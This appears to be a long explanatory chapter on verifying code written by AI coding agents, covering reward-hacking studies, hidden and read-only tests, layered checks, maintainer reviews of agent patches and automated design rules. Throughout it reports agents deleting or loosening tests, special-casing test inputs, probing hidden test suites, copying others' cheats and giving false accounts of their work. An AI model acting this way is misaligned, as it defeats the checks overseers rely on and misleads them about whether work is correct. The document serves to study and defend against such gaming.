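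Claude Fable 5.1, working as a coding agent, produced secure solutions for about $10 each. But Haynes estimates that reviewing everything from the same run would take about $7,800 worth of a person's time, because nobody can tell which patches are secure without reading them all. The estimate comes from a company that sells an alternative to this kind of review.

False alarms are less of a problem when an agent can deal with them. The shop could block any change that builds a database command by joining pieces of text. This rule would sometimes reject harmless code, but the agent can rewrite the line in the safe form within seconds, and nobody has to decide whether the original was dangerous. The same approach would be risky with vague warnings, because an agent might silence them without making the code safer.

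## Do the checks still count when the agent can write or change them?

An agent that can silence an analyser's warning can often change the tests and the type checker's settings too, because they are all in the same codebase. Passing a check is evidence that code works only if nobody fitted the code to the check. Code can be fitted to a check in several ways, and not all of them involve cheating.

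If an agent misreads the task and writes both the code and the tests, both will contain the same mistake. For example, if it wrongly assumes that a payment service takes amounts in cents, its mock of the service will also accept cents, and the tests will pass.

An agent can also fit the code to tests it can see. In the crudest form, the code recognises a test's input and returns the expected answer without computing it. Repeated attempts can also get wrong code past the tests without any such trick. Suppose a wrong version of the refund function has a 5% chance of passing, and the agent submits ten such versions. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

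The agent can also change the check itself, by deleting a failing test, loosening its pass condition or switching off a rule. The checks can then pass without the code being fixed. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a good score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Reward hacking is hard to measure because dishonest and honest solutions can both pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that no honest solution can pass. The researchers took tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic programming problems, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written task. In one version, the model changed a single expected value, for example requiring a function to return 3 when it should return 2. In another, it kept the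 original test and added a contradictory copy. For SWE-bench, the researchers kept only altered tests that both the human fix and the unrepaired code failed.

The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. They were told not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed test value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed test value.

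Teams don't write impossible tests on purpose, but they do write unfair ones, like some in SWE-bench Verified. An agent can pass those only by guessing, remembering the answer or cheating.

Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on the shorter problems. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and OpenAI's older model o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time with the loosest prompt. With the strictest, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. The loosest prompt told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which is impossible when they conflict, so some of the passes counted as cheating may have been attempts to obey. On SWE-bench, a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

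Letting the agent flag a task for a person and stop worked better there. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

### One model, three estimates

In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed.

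| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. A team that merges whatever passes the checks, without looking for cheating, is using the method in the bottom row.

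### Do newer models still cheat?

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. The newest figures differ widely between developers. In December, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) reported cheating rates between 0.7% and 9.5% for recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-6 Astra. Its tracker gave 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

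A low rate on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. For CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety hid a file with the finished answer in each task and did not explicitly forbid its use. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* reported in September that GPT-6 Astra cheated in 48.2% of the trials, the lowest rate among the models tested. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated on 5% of the game tasks but on 100% of the complex reports and knowledge questions. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported that by October Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11%. Some people wouldn't call it cheating to open a file that wasn't explicitly forbidden, which may explain part of the gap between the two benchmarks.

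Models also seem to cheat more on harder problems. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still went looking for the answer, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks they learned to do this in training environments where there was an answer to find. A team would therefore see the most cheating on hard tasks, where it most needs its checks.

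OpenAI's (2026) system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a test that paired very hard security problems with a tempting shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI warns that this does not establish how Astra would behave elsewhere. METR also worries that a future model with few visible faults may have learned to evade detection.

Cheating also happens outside benchmarks. Rogero cites an analysis of real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce, which found agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the transcripts were severe cases.

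Agents that share their work can also copy each other's cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told 20,111 agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that saw no earlier submissions, 33% cheated. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Among those that saw a cheat rejected by an AI reviewer, 34% did. That is close to the rate among agents with nothing to copy, so the reviewer's rejection may have prevented much of the copying, although Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. Most agents still copied a cheat that was only labeled "rejected".

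### Three gates in a row

A team might accept that each gate is weak and rely on having several. Suppose a type checker, an analyser and a test suite catch 60%, 50% and 40% of faults. If their misses are independent, the share that gets past all of them is

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12, or 12%.

Of 100 faults, the first gate leaves 40, the second 20 and the third 12. But if the strongest gate also catches every fault that the weaker ones catch, the weaker ones add nothing and 40 faults get through. Gates that catch different faults can leave fewer than 12. In the refund function, separate types for cents and euros could catch the mix-up between them, an analyser could catch the injection flaw, and a property-based test could catch the error with the second partial refund, but all three would miss the error with the 30-day deadline.

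The misses needn't overlap completely to spoil the calculation. Suppose half the faults are easy and half are hard:

| | First gate catches | Second gate catches | Third gate catches | Share that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy faults | 90% | 80% | 70% | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6% |
| Hard faults | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 50.4% |
| All faults | 60% | 50% | 40% | 25.5% |

Each gate catches the same share of faults as before, and within each row the misses are independent. Yet twice as many faults get through, because faults that are hard for one gate to catch are also hard for the others.

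Knight and Leveson found this pattern among programmers in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several people write the same program separately and taking the majority output. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran them all on a million random inputs. Most versions rarely failed, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

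The calculation also assumes that the gates still catch 60%, 50% and 40% of the faults in code that an agent has revised until it passes them. Those rates would normally come from code that hadn't been revised to pass the gates, so the true rates could be lower.

### Keeping the checks away from the author

The most direct remedy is to hide the tests from the agent. When Zhong and colleagues did this, successful cheating fell to near zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. StrongDM, which bars humans from reviewing code, keeps test scenarios outside the codebase to prevent such cheating.

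If the server tells the agent which hidden test failed and why, the agent can fit its next version to that test, which is then no longer held out. A team can report only that something failed, limit the number of attempts and replace the tests from time to time, though the agent then gets less help fixing honest mistakes. The agent may also try to learn what the tests contain. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol use its intermediate submissions to get information about a hidden test suite. Hidden tests therefore have to run where the submitted code can't read them or send anything back to the agent.

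A team can also let the agent read the tests but not change them. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, this restored performance on ordinary tasks and worked well against models that mostly cheated by editing tests, such as Claude Opus 4.1. It did not stop code that gave special answers to the tests. The researchers undid any edits to the tests before scoring, and a team's server can do the same by running its own copy of the tests and settings instead of the agent's. But tests sometimes have to change. If the shop adopts the 30-day deadline, an old test that refunds a two-month-old order must be removed, and someone has to approve the removal.

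A gate can also require new tests to fail on the old code. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark that applies this rule in *Introducing FrontierCode*, from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. They see the rule as a check that the agent understood the problem well enough to write an effective test. For a bug fix, failing on the old code is good evidence that the test touches the bug. For a new feature, it is almost worthless as evidence, because any test that calls a new function, such as `refund`, will fail on code that lacks it. A test with the wrong expected answer can also fail on the old code and pass on the new. The rule doesn't suit clean-ups, whose tests should pass on both versions.

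Even so, it is a better rule than just requiring a pull request to include tests. Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, point out that a test file with a matching name may not exercise the changed code. They also had a language model judge whether the evidence in a pull request addressed the change. Its verdicts agreed with human labels in only 4% to 60% of cases, depending on the kind of evidence, and the two human raters agreed only weakly with each other.

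Finally, someone else can write the tests from the task, without seeing the code. Safety standards require this for the most critical software. A second person or agent may not repeat the author's mistake with cents and euros. But Knight and Leveson's students also worked separately, and they still failed on the same inputs. Agents that use the same model probably have even more in common than those students did, whether they write tests or review code.

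Lu and colleagues test their gates by having each task's author act as a lazy or hostile programmer and try to pass with a wrong solution. The author also writes a correct solution that differs from the reference, to check whether the gate accepts it. A team could run both tests before relying on a gate.

Instructions not to cheat are easy to add but unreliable. According to All Things How, they lowered Claude Opus 4.7's cheating rate on impossible coding tasks from 45% to 12.5%. But in an older METR test that Rogero cites, the rate was still 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat."

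### Reading changes to the gates

A person should still read any change that could weaken a gate. Suppose the shop has a test for fault (c), the second partial refund, and the agent's pull request contains this edit:

```diff
 def test_second_refund():
     order = make_order(total=5000)
     refund(order.id, 3000)
-    with pytest.raises(RefundError):
-        refund(order.id, 3000)
+    refund(order.id, 3000)
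```

The old test required the function to reject a second €30 refund on a €50 order, but the new one requires it to pay. All tests now pass, and they enforce the overpayment. No automatic check can determine whether this edit is wrong, because the shop might have decided to pay some customers extra as compensation, so someone who knows the shop's policy has to judge it.

Reviewing changes to the checks takes much less reading than reviewing the whole pull request. A script can list deleted or skipped tests, altered expected results, new suppression comments, and changes to settings or to the rules about what blocks a merge. An added test is usually harmless because it can only cause more code to be rejected. The exception is a test that also alters something other tests share, such as a stand-in payment service. If the agent's own tests are the only evidence that a new feature works, a person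 should also check their expected results, because those results have become the specification.

Language models can help with the search but shouldn't make the decision. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, models used as monitors detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, which are closer to real work. The agent's own account can't replace the diff and the server's results either. In a test that OpenAI designed to provoke misreporting, GPT-5.6 Sol gave false accounts of its coding work four times as often as Astra. These could include claims to have verified the work.

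## Why do maintainers reject changes that pass the tests?

A maintainer may refuse a change that passes the tests even if the shop hides its tests from the agent, a person reads every edit to the gates, and the agent doesn't cheat. Passing shows only that the code agrees with the tests. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm distinguished verification, which means checking whether the team is building the product right, from validation, which means checking whether it is building the right product. The missing 30-day deadline, fault (f) in the refund function, is a failure of validation.

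### From the need to the code

Two other descriptions stand between what the shop needs and the code that runs. Each can lose something that the one above it contained.

| Link | In the refund example | What checks it against the link above |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Staff refund at most what the customer paid, within 30 days | |
| Stated requirement | "Let customers claim refunds" | Nothing automatic |
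| Tests, types or specification | A refund larger than the order's total must fail | Nothing automatic |
| Code | The function `refund` | Tests, type checker, proof checker |

These gates and static analysers check only the bottom row, so they cannot detect when a test misrepresents the task or the task misrepresents the need.

Fault (f), the missing deadline, arose because whoever wrote the task left out the 30 days, which the staff know about. Fault (c), the second partial refund, probably arose when the agent interpreted the task. The task's author surely meant that customers can't get back more than they paid, but the agent checked each request separately. The agent's own tests would probably contain the same mistake.

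Someone from the refunds desk could try the finished page on a few real orders, including an old one, and say whether the result is what the shop wants. Software teams call this acceptance testing. It checks the program directly against the need, and the tester doesn't have to read any code.

### Who knows the right answer?

Finding an oracle for a test, meaning a way to tell whether the output is correct, is often harder than finding inputs. Researchers call this the oracle problem, and Barr, Harman and colleagues surveyed the work on it in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015). Some oracles come from a specification, and others from related material, such as an earlier version of the program or its documentation. A few need no knowledge of the program, because a crash is almost always wrong. Where none of these exists, a person has to judge the output.

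A tool that generates random orders would soon try a refund on one that is 60 days old, which exposes fault (f). The function would pay €20 and return a polite message, but the tool couldn't identify this as a failure, because the function doesn't crash, the shop has no older refund program to compare it with, and the task doesn't mention dates. A tester might even add a plausible rule that the same request should get the same answer on any day, and the correct program would break that rule.

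The shop's records might help. If staff have never refunded an order older than 30 days, an agent with access to past payments could detect the pattern and flag it for staff to explain. But the pattern could be a policy, a habit or a coincidence, and somebody at the shop still has to say which.

### Does the person reading the diff know any better?

People who want to drop line-by-line review can reasonably reply that a colleague reading the refund function has the same code and task description as the automated checks. If nobody wrote the deadline down, the colleague may not know about it either. Bacchelli and Bird's interviews at Microsoft support this, since reviewers there said the hardest part of reviewing was working out why the author had made a change.

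So reading the diff doesn't guarantee validation, which depends on whether the reader knows things that nobody wrote down. A programmer who once worked with the refunds desk might stop at the line `if amount > order.total` and ask what other conditions apply, while a new colleague would probably let it pass. The same programmer might also have asked that question on reading the task, before any code existed. But the code shows every decision the agent made that the task didn't specify, and a vague request can look complete until someone sees the code written from it.

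The reply is more convincing when the reviewer is a random teammate than when the reviewer owns that part of the system, as open-source maintainers usually do. If maintainers only rechecked what the tests already cover, they would accept nearly every change that passes.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026, METR tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from Python projects. It recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which builds documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They worked on GitHub and either accepted each patch or requested changes, without being told who had written it. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's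 tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them to check whether good patches were failing the tests.

Maintainers aren't perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally merged for the same tasks. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treated 68% as the best score a patch writer could expect and divided the agents' results by it. The table shows the calculation with rounded averages over the five models.

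| | Passes the tests | Maintainers would merge |
|---|---|---|
| Human patches | 100% | 68% |
| Agents' patches, share of all tasks | about 56% | about 21% |
| Agents' patches, relative to the human ones | about 56% | about 31% |

METR found that maintainers would have merged about 37% of the agents' test-passing patches and 68% of the humans'. It concludes that roughly half of the agents' test-passing patches would not be merged, even after adjusting for inconsistent reviewers. With that adjustment, the share of agent patches that maintainers would merge was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests, compared with 34.9 points without it.

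The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so chance could have moved it by about 13 points in either direction, and METR's error margins don't account for this. The adjusted gap would be about 18 points if the figure were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%. The gap also appeared in each project separately, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the same projects had previously accepted all of them. Some standards had probably changed, and some decisions depend on who is reviewing. Human review is therefore a shifting standard, whereas an automated gate gives the same result on the same code every time. On average, the maintainers judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to mergeable, so most of the disagreement was about finishing touches. When METR repeated the analysis and counted any patch that maintainers rated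 more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the agents' scores were again about half their test-based scores.

### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers chose one main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't solve the problem properly, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests might have caught the first two problems, and when researchers strengthened this benchmark's tests, many more patches did fail. So part of the 24-point gap comes from weak tests rather than from human judgement that no automated check could replace.

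The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers flagged more of its passing patches for not working properly. The share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly rose with Claude Opus 4, though many more of its patches failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models. If this pattern has continued, quality, which tests don't measure, would account for a growing share of the rejections of newer models' patches.

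METR also converted both sets of verdicts into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' verdicts. METR is confident that the difference is large but has little confidence in the rest of the calculation, because the benchmark's tasks vary too little in length.

The study put the agents at a disadvantage in several ways. They had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would have answered the reviewer's comments and tried again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and doesn't claim that the models are incapable of meeting maintainers' standards. The maintainers also couldn't run the tests or style checks, because the projects' servers no longer supported such an old version of the code, so they knew only that the patches had passed an automatic check.

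Other features of the study favoured the agents. METR removed leftover debugging files from the patches and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The patches were unlabelled, but maintainers may have recognised the human ones from their own projects or spotted habits typical of AI, which could have affected the comparison in either direction.

The study assumes that maintainers would have refused every patch that failed the tests. METR had them review failed patches from 27 tasks, and they would have accepted a patch on only one of those tasks, which supports the assumption for these three projects. OpenAI's audit found overly strict tests in many tasks elsewhere in the benchmark, so the assumption might not hold there.

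The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' verdicts were improving more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year. When METR included only models that had been the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error. The study therefore provides little evidence about the size of the gap for models released since.

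### An earlier study with larger changes

METR had found a bigger gap in a smaller study in August 2025. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis, and checked the results with the human developers' tests, which the agent couldn't see. The agent passed on 38% of attempts. METR staff then read 15 of its pull requests, four of which had passed, and judged none ready to merge.

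| Problem | Share of the 4 that passed the tests | Share of the 11 that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 75% | 89% |
| Style, formatting or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other quality problems | 50% | 64% |

Pull requests that passed the tests differed little from those that failed, except in whether the code worked. Only four pull requests passed, so each counts for 25 percentage points and the percentages in that column are very rough. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing pull request mergeable, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers took for the whole job.

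A linter, a formatter and a type checker would have reported most of the problems in the fourth row, and the agent could have fixed them before anyone looked. A coverage rule would have caught some of the missing tests. So part of the August gap came from using tests as the only check. The later study better shows what maintainers object to, because real maintainers reviewed the patches without knowing who had written them. But its changes were small, averaging 17 lines for the human versions, compared with more than 500 in August. Larger changes involve more decisions that the tests don't cover, which may be why nothing passed in August.

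### Writing the maintainer's judgement down

FrontierCode, a benchmark by Lu and colleagues at Cognition, is based on the idea that maintainers can write down what they care about that tests leave out. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. For each one, they listed criteria for judging solutions. Some criteria are blockers, which a solution must meet before the maintainer would merge it. The rest cover things the maintainer would like but not insist on, such as readability.

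| What the maintainer cares about | How the benchmark checks it |
|---|---|
| The code solves the problem | Hidden tests; on complex tasks, a language model first adapts them to the agent's design |
| Nothing else breaks, and the style is right | The project's own build, test and style commands |
| The agent's tests are useful | They must fail on the old code |
| The change stays within its task | Limits on files and lines, sometimes with a language model's opinion on where the edits belong |
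| The code is well made | A language model scores the diff against a written criterion |

Adapting the tests avoids one problem with SWE-bench, whose tests sometimes reject a good patch because it uses a different function name. But a model that adapts a test too loosely could let a wrong solution pass.

One task shows the kind of judgement that Lu and colleagues wanted to capture. A C++ project needed a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print every warning in the same way, and the agent had to use it everywhere. For warnings of several lines, the maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the function. In simplified form:

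```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote this instead:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, because `LOG_WARNING()` currently writes to `std::cerr`, the standard channel for error messages, so a test of the output can't distinguish them. But if someone later makes `LOG_WARNING()` write to a file, the second line will still go to the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the agent scored zero on the task even though its code worked. The copied helper in the refund function, fault (e), also causes trouble only when someone changes the original.

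### Scores from June to October

In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all gets a weighted mark for the full list of criteria. The share of solutions that a maintainer would merge is therefore at least as high as the score, and usually higher. For example, an agent that passes the blockers on 6 of 10 tasks, with an average mark of 80% on those six, scores 48%, although a maintainer would merge 60% of its solutions.

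Version 1.1 of FrontierCode also scores a run zero if the agent looked up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) made the tasks harder. The tasks now come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blockers, and their reference solutions change 89% more lines on average.

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Change in points | Score on version 2.0 |
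|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | −9.1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | −10.5 | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | −19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | −21.2 | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | −26.5 | 17.7% |

Scores fell between versions because the tasks got harder. The two leaders lost about 10 points and the others lost 19 to 27. Since the score can't exceed the share of solutions that clear every blocker, Claude Opus 5.5 cleared them all at least 45.5% of the time, on tasks the developers had deliberately made demanding. Agents therefore now meet maintainers' written standards about as often as they fail to.

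Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that an agent can infer from the request and the existing code. If a task reports a bug and the same bug exists in similar code nearby, the agent should fix both. Fault (d), the refund on a stranger's order, could be another example. If the shop's other pages all check that an order belongs to the customer, an agent should infer that the refund page must do so too. The 30-day deadline, however, cannot be inferred from the code. Cognition wants agents to work without repeated clarifications, but asking is the only reliable way to learn a rule that nobody has written down.

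Version 2.0 also casts doubt on merged human code as a standard. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in version 1.0. The developers' audits frequently found subtle cases that the merged changes had missed, and one found a security vulnerability in a project's merged code. These findings fit with METR's maintainers sending back some human patches.

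Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and has an interest in how people measure such agents. It keeps the benchmark's tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the criteria. Epoch AI lists the results but takes them from Cognition, so this isn't an independent replication. Cognition's main claim about quality is also loosely worded. Its June announcement says in one place that the benchmark's rate of false positives (wrong solutions that pass) is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, and in another that the benchmark makes 81% fewer errors of either kind than other leading benchmarks. Because a language model scores the code quality criteria, a low score may sometimes reflect the grader's mistake.

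### Can a team use such criteria as a gate?

On the benchmark, a program uses the maintainers' criteria to accept or reject each solution without asking them again. A team could hope to check its own changes the same way, but writing the criteria takes a lot of time. Spending 40 hours on a task is worthwhile when dozens of models attempt it several times each. In an ordinary project, a change goes in once, and a maintainer could use those 40 hours to write the code instead, or to read the agent's version many times over.

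The maintainers also had the advantage of knowing a good solution to each task before they wrote the criteria, and they revised the criteria after trying them on other solutions. The rule about multi-line warnings looks like one added after someone saw an agent take a shortcut. In everyday work, a maintainer would have to anticipate the shortcut, or else read the code, notice it, and write a rule for next time.

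Some rules do carry over to later changes. "All warnings go through `LOG_WARNING()`" can become a linter rule that forbids writing to `std::cerr` directly, so the project would never need to discuss it again. Limits on which files a change may touch are also easy to reuse. Maintainers will have less to object to if the project turns their recurring objections into rules. But a rule records a judgement that someone has already made, and people must still judge for each new task whether it needs a refund deadline or whether anyone needs the feature.

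A team could also write its conventions into a general instruction and have a language model apply it to every change. That would be an AI reviewer rather than a fixed rule, and how well it worked would depend on the model.

### What happens to agents' pull requests on GitHub

Benchmark tasks start with a problem that somebody wanted solved, but on GitHub agents also open pull requests that nobody asked for, and maintainers reject those for other reasons. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected pull requests by five agents in popular projects. They attributed 35.7% of the rejections to the agent, mostly because checks failed or a reviewer said that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, because someone else had already fixed the problem, a newer change had replaced this one, or the pull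 request had gone stale. The researchers found no visible reason for the remaining 33.1%.

Other studies traced even fewer rejections to the code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) attributed 22% of 600 rejections to the code and 31% to the pull request itself, for example because it duplicated another. The largest group, 38%, never got a meaningful response from a person. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), technical problems explained only 4.4% of 92 rejections. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 rejected bug fixes and found that lost relevance was the most common theme, ahead of faulty implementation; 17.3% of the fixes had simply been inactive for a long time.

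These figures vary so much partly because maintainers often close a pull request without explaining why. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear feedback on 67.9% of the rejected pull requests in its sample. If Peralta and colleagues had left out the cases without a visible reason, the share of rejections attributed to the agent would have been 53% instead of 35.7%. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study that found functional failures dominant among rejected pull requests with review comments. Maintainers may comment mainly when a change is worth fixing, so these pull requests probably aren't typical of those rejected without comment.

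Maintainers seem to rarely reject a change explicitly after reviewing it. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected 16 of 326 closed fixes (4.9%) after reviewing them and having them revised, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 30 (9.2%).

Better tests wouldn't prevent maintainers from rejecting duplicates, outdated fixes or features the project doesn't want. Some projects already use bots to close stale pull requests and flag likely duplicates, but deciding that a working feature is unwanted is a judgement about the product. Many of the rejected changes were never reviewed at all. Those rejections are evidence that maintainers lack time, which is the main argument for automated gates.

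Of the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read, 79.1% had no visible request for changes. In 15.4%, a reviewer asked for revisions or added commits, commonly to supply missing tests, fix the build settings or follow a local convention. Some of the rest may have been small and obviously correct, and others may have been merged with little review, but the public record doesn't show which.

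### Rejecting a change because it looks like AI

Some maintainers now reject whole categories of pull requests. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled "slop", meaning low-value AI output, and found 1,786. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May and stayed near that level through July. Maintainers merged few of them and typically closed them within three days, most without giving a reason.

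When maintainers gave reasons, these included a failed build, opposition to AI in principle, and a feeling that the code looked machine-made. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* lists seven reasons that appear only for agents' pull requests, including a lack of confidence in AI and excessive size. A maintainer who rejects code because of who wrote it isn't checking the code and may turn away good changes, but this can still be sensible when time is short. The median slop pull request changed 37 lines, which is quick to read, but the maintainer also has to work out whether the change is needed and whether its author understands it. Only 14% of the contributors had disclosed that they used AI.

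The count covers only the 76 projects, out of 10,000, that label or rename such pull requests. Two of them, Hugging Face's Transformers and the Python library Click, account for about 42% of the pull requests counted. The true number is surely higher, though Raskin and colleagues discarded about 9% of their initial matches as false alarms.

### Does the evidence fit the change?

A maintainer with little time could at least check whether a pull request includes evidence for its claims. Dautovi and Wu tried to measure this with VeeReview, a tool based on the V-model, an engineering diagram that pairs each stage of development with a check. The diagram matches requirements with acceptance tests, system design with system tests, architecture with integration tests, and individual modules with unit tests. VeeReview looks for both halves of each pair in the pull request. It applies a fixed rule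 to the changed files for modules and unit tests, and uses a language model to judge the other three pairs.

Dautovi and Wu compared 1,454 pull requests by agents with 1,454 by humans from the same 741 projects, matched by date and roughly by size. They had predicted that agents would leave out the check more often, but for every pair, the tool reported that humans left it out more often.

| Work and its check | Agents: check missing | People: check missing |
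|---|---|---|
| Requirement and acceptance test | 64.8% | 74.0% |
| System design and system test | 56.8% | 70.1% |
| Architecture and integration test | 61.2% | 64.5% |
| Module and unit test | 42.3% | 48.4% |

Much of the difference may come from presentation. Agents linked 29.7% of their pull requests to a reported issue, while people linked 11.6%, and the language model read those descriptions when it looked for evidence. When Dautovi and Wu adjusted for linked issues, included tests and change size, the agents' lead shrank on the pairs that the model judged and disappeared on the pair that the fixed rule decided. A tidy description with a linked issue helps a reviewer, but it doesn't mean the code was checked more thoroughly.

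A quarter of the tool's verdicts on individual pairs also changed when it judged the same pull requests again under identical settings. It performed worst on requirements, the pair closest to validation. In a sample of 25 pull requests, it never found that a requirement had matching evidence, whereas the people who settled the reference labels found it in at least 16.

That makes the figures in the table a poor basis for comparing agents with people. It also suggests that a gate for this part of a maintainer's work would be hard to tune. A team tunes a gate by comparing its verdicts with correct ones, and here the two human raters, using the same definitions, agreed only weakly on which verdicts were correct.

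## Can design and maintainability be checked automatically?

Maintainers reject some working code because of its design. Part of that judgement is easy to automate, since a program can count the lines in a function or list which parts of a system use which others. It's much harder to automate the judgement that a function is unnecessary because the project already has one like it.

### Counting lines and paths

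Linters can measure a function's length, its number of arguments and its cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through it. Complexity starts at 1 and goes up by one at each point where the code can branch. The `refund` function has one `if`, so its complexity is 2, while `money_text` has a complexity of 1. A common limit is 10. Other tools look for duplicated code.

Both functions would pass any reasonable limit with all six faults in place. This is expected for five of the faults, because these measures are about how hard code is to read and change, not whether it works. But the limits also miss the copied helper, fault (e), which is a maintainability problem.

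### Which part may use which

An architecture test checks the connections between parts of a program. Suppose the shop keeps its web pages in one folder and the code that handles orders in another, and wants every refund to go through `refund`. An ordinary test can enforce that:

```python
def test_pages_do_not_move_money():
    for page in Path("shop/pages").rglob("*.py"):
        assert "payments" not in imported_modules(page), (
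            f"{page}: call refund() in shop/services, "
            "which checks the order first")
```

The helper `imported_modules` lists what a file imports. If an agent writes a new page that calls the payment service directly, without comparing the amount with the order, the test fails even if the page works. The failure message includes the rule, so the agent can usually fix the page without help. A page could still reach the payment service through another file, which a stricter test would catch by following imports from file to file.

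Such tests can only express rules about imports, file names and folders, and somebody first has to decide how to divide the system.

### The copied helper

Duplicate-detection tools compare the text or structure of code. They usually ignore very short matches, because one-line functions often look alike, and `money_text` is one line long. The shop's older helper might also produce the same text by a different method, in which case the tools would find no match. To catch fault (e), a checker has to recognize that the two functions serve the same purpose.

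Even then, keeping two functions could be better than merging them if the accountants' reports and the customers' messages may need different formats next year.

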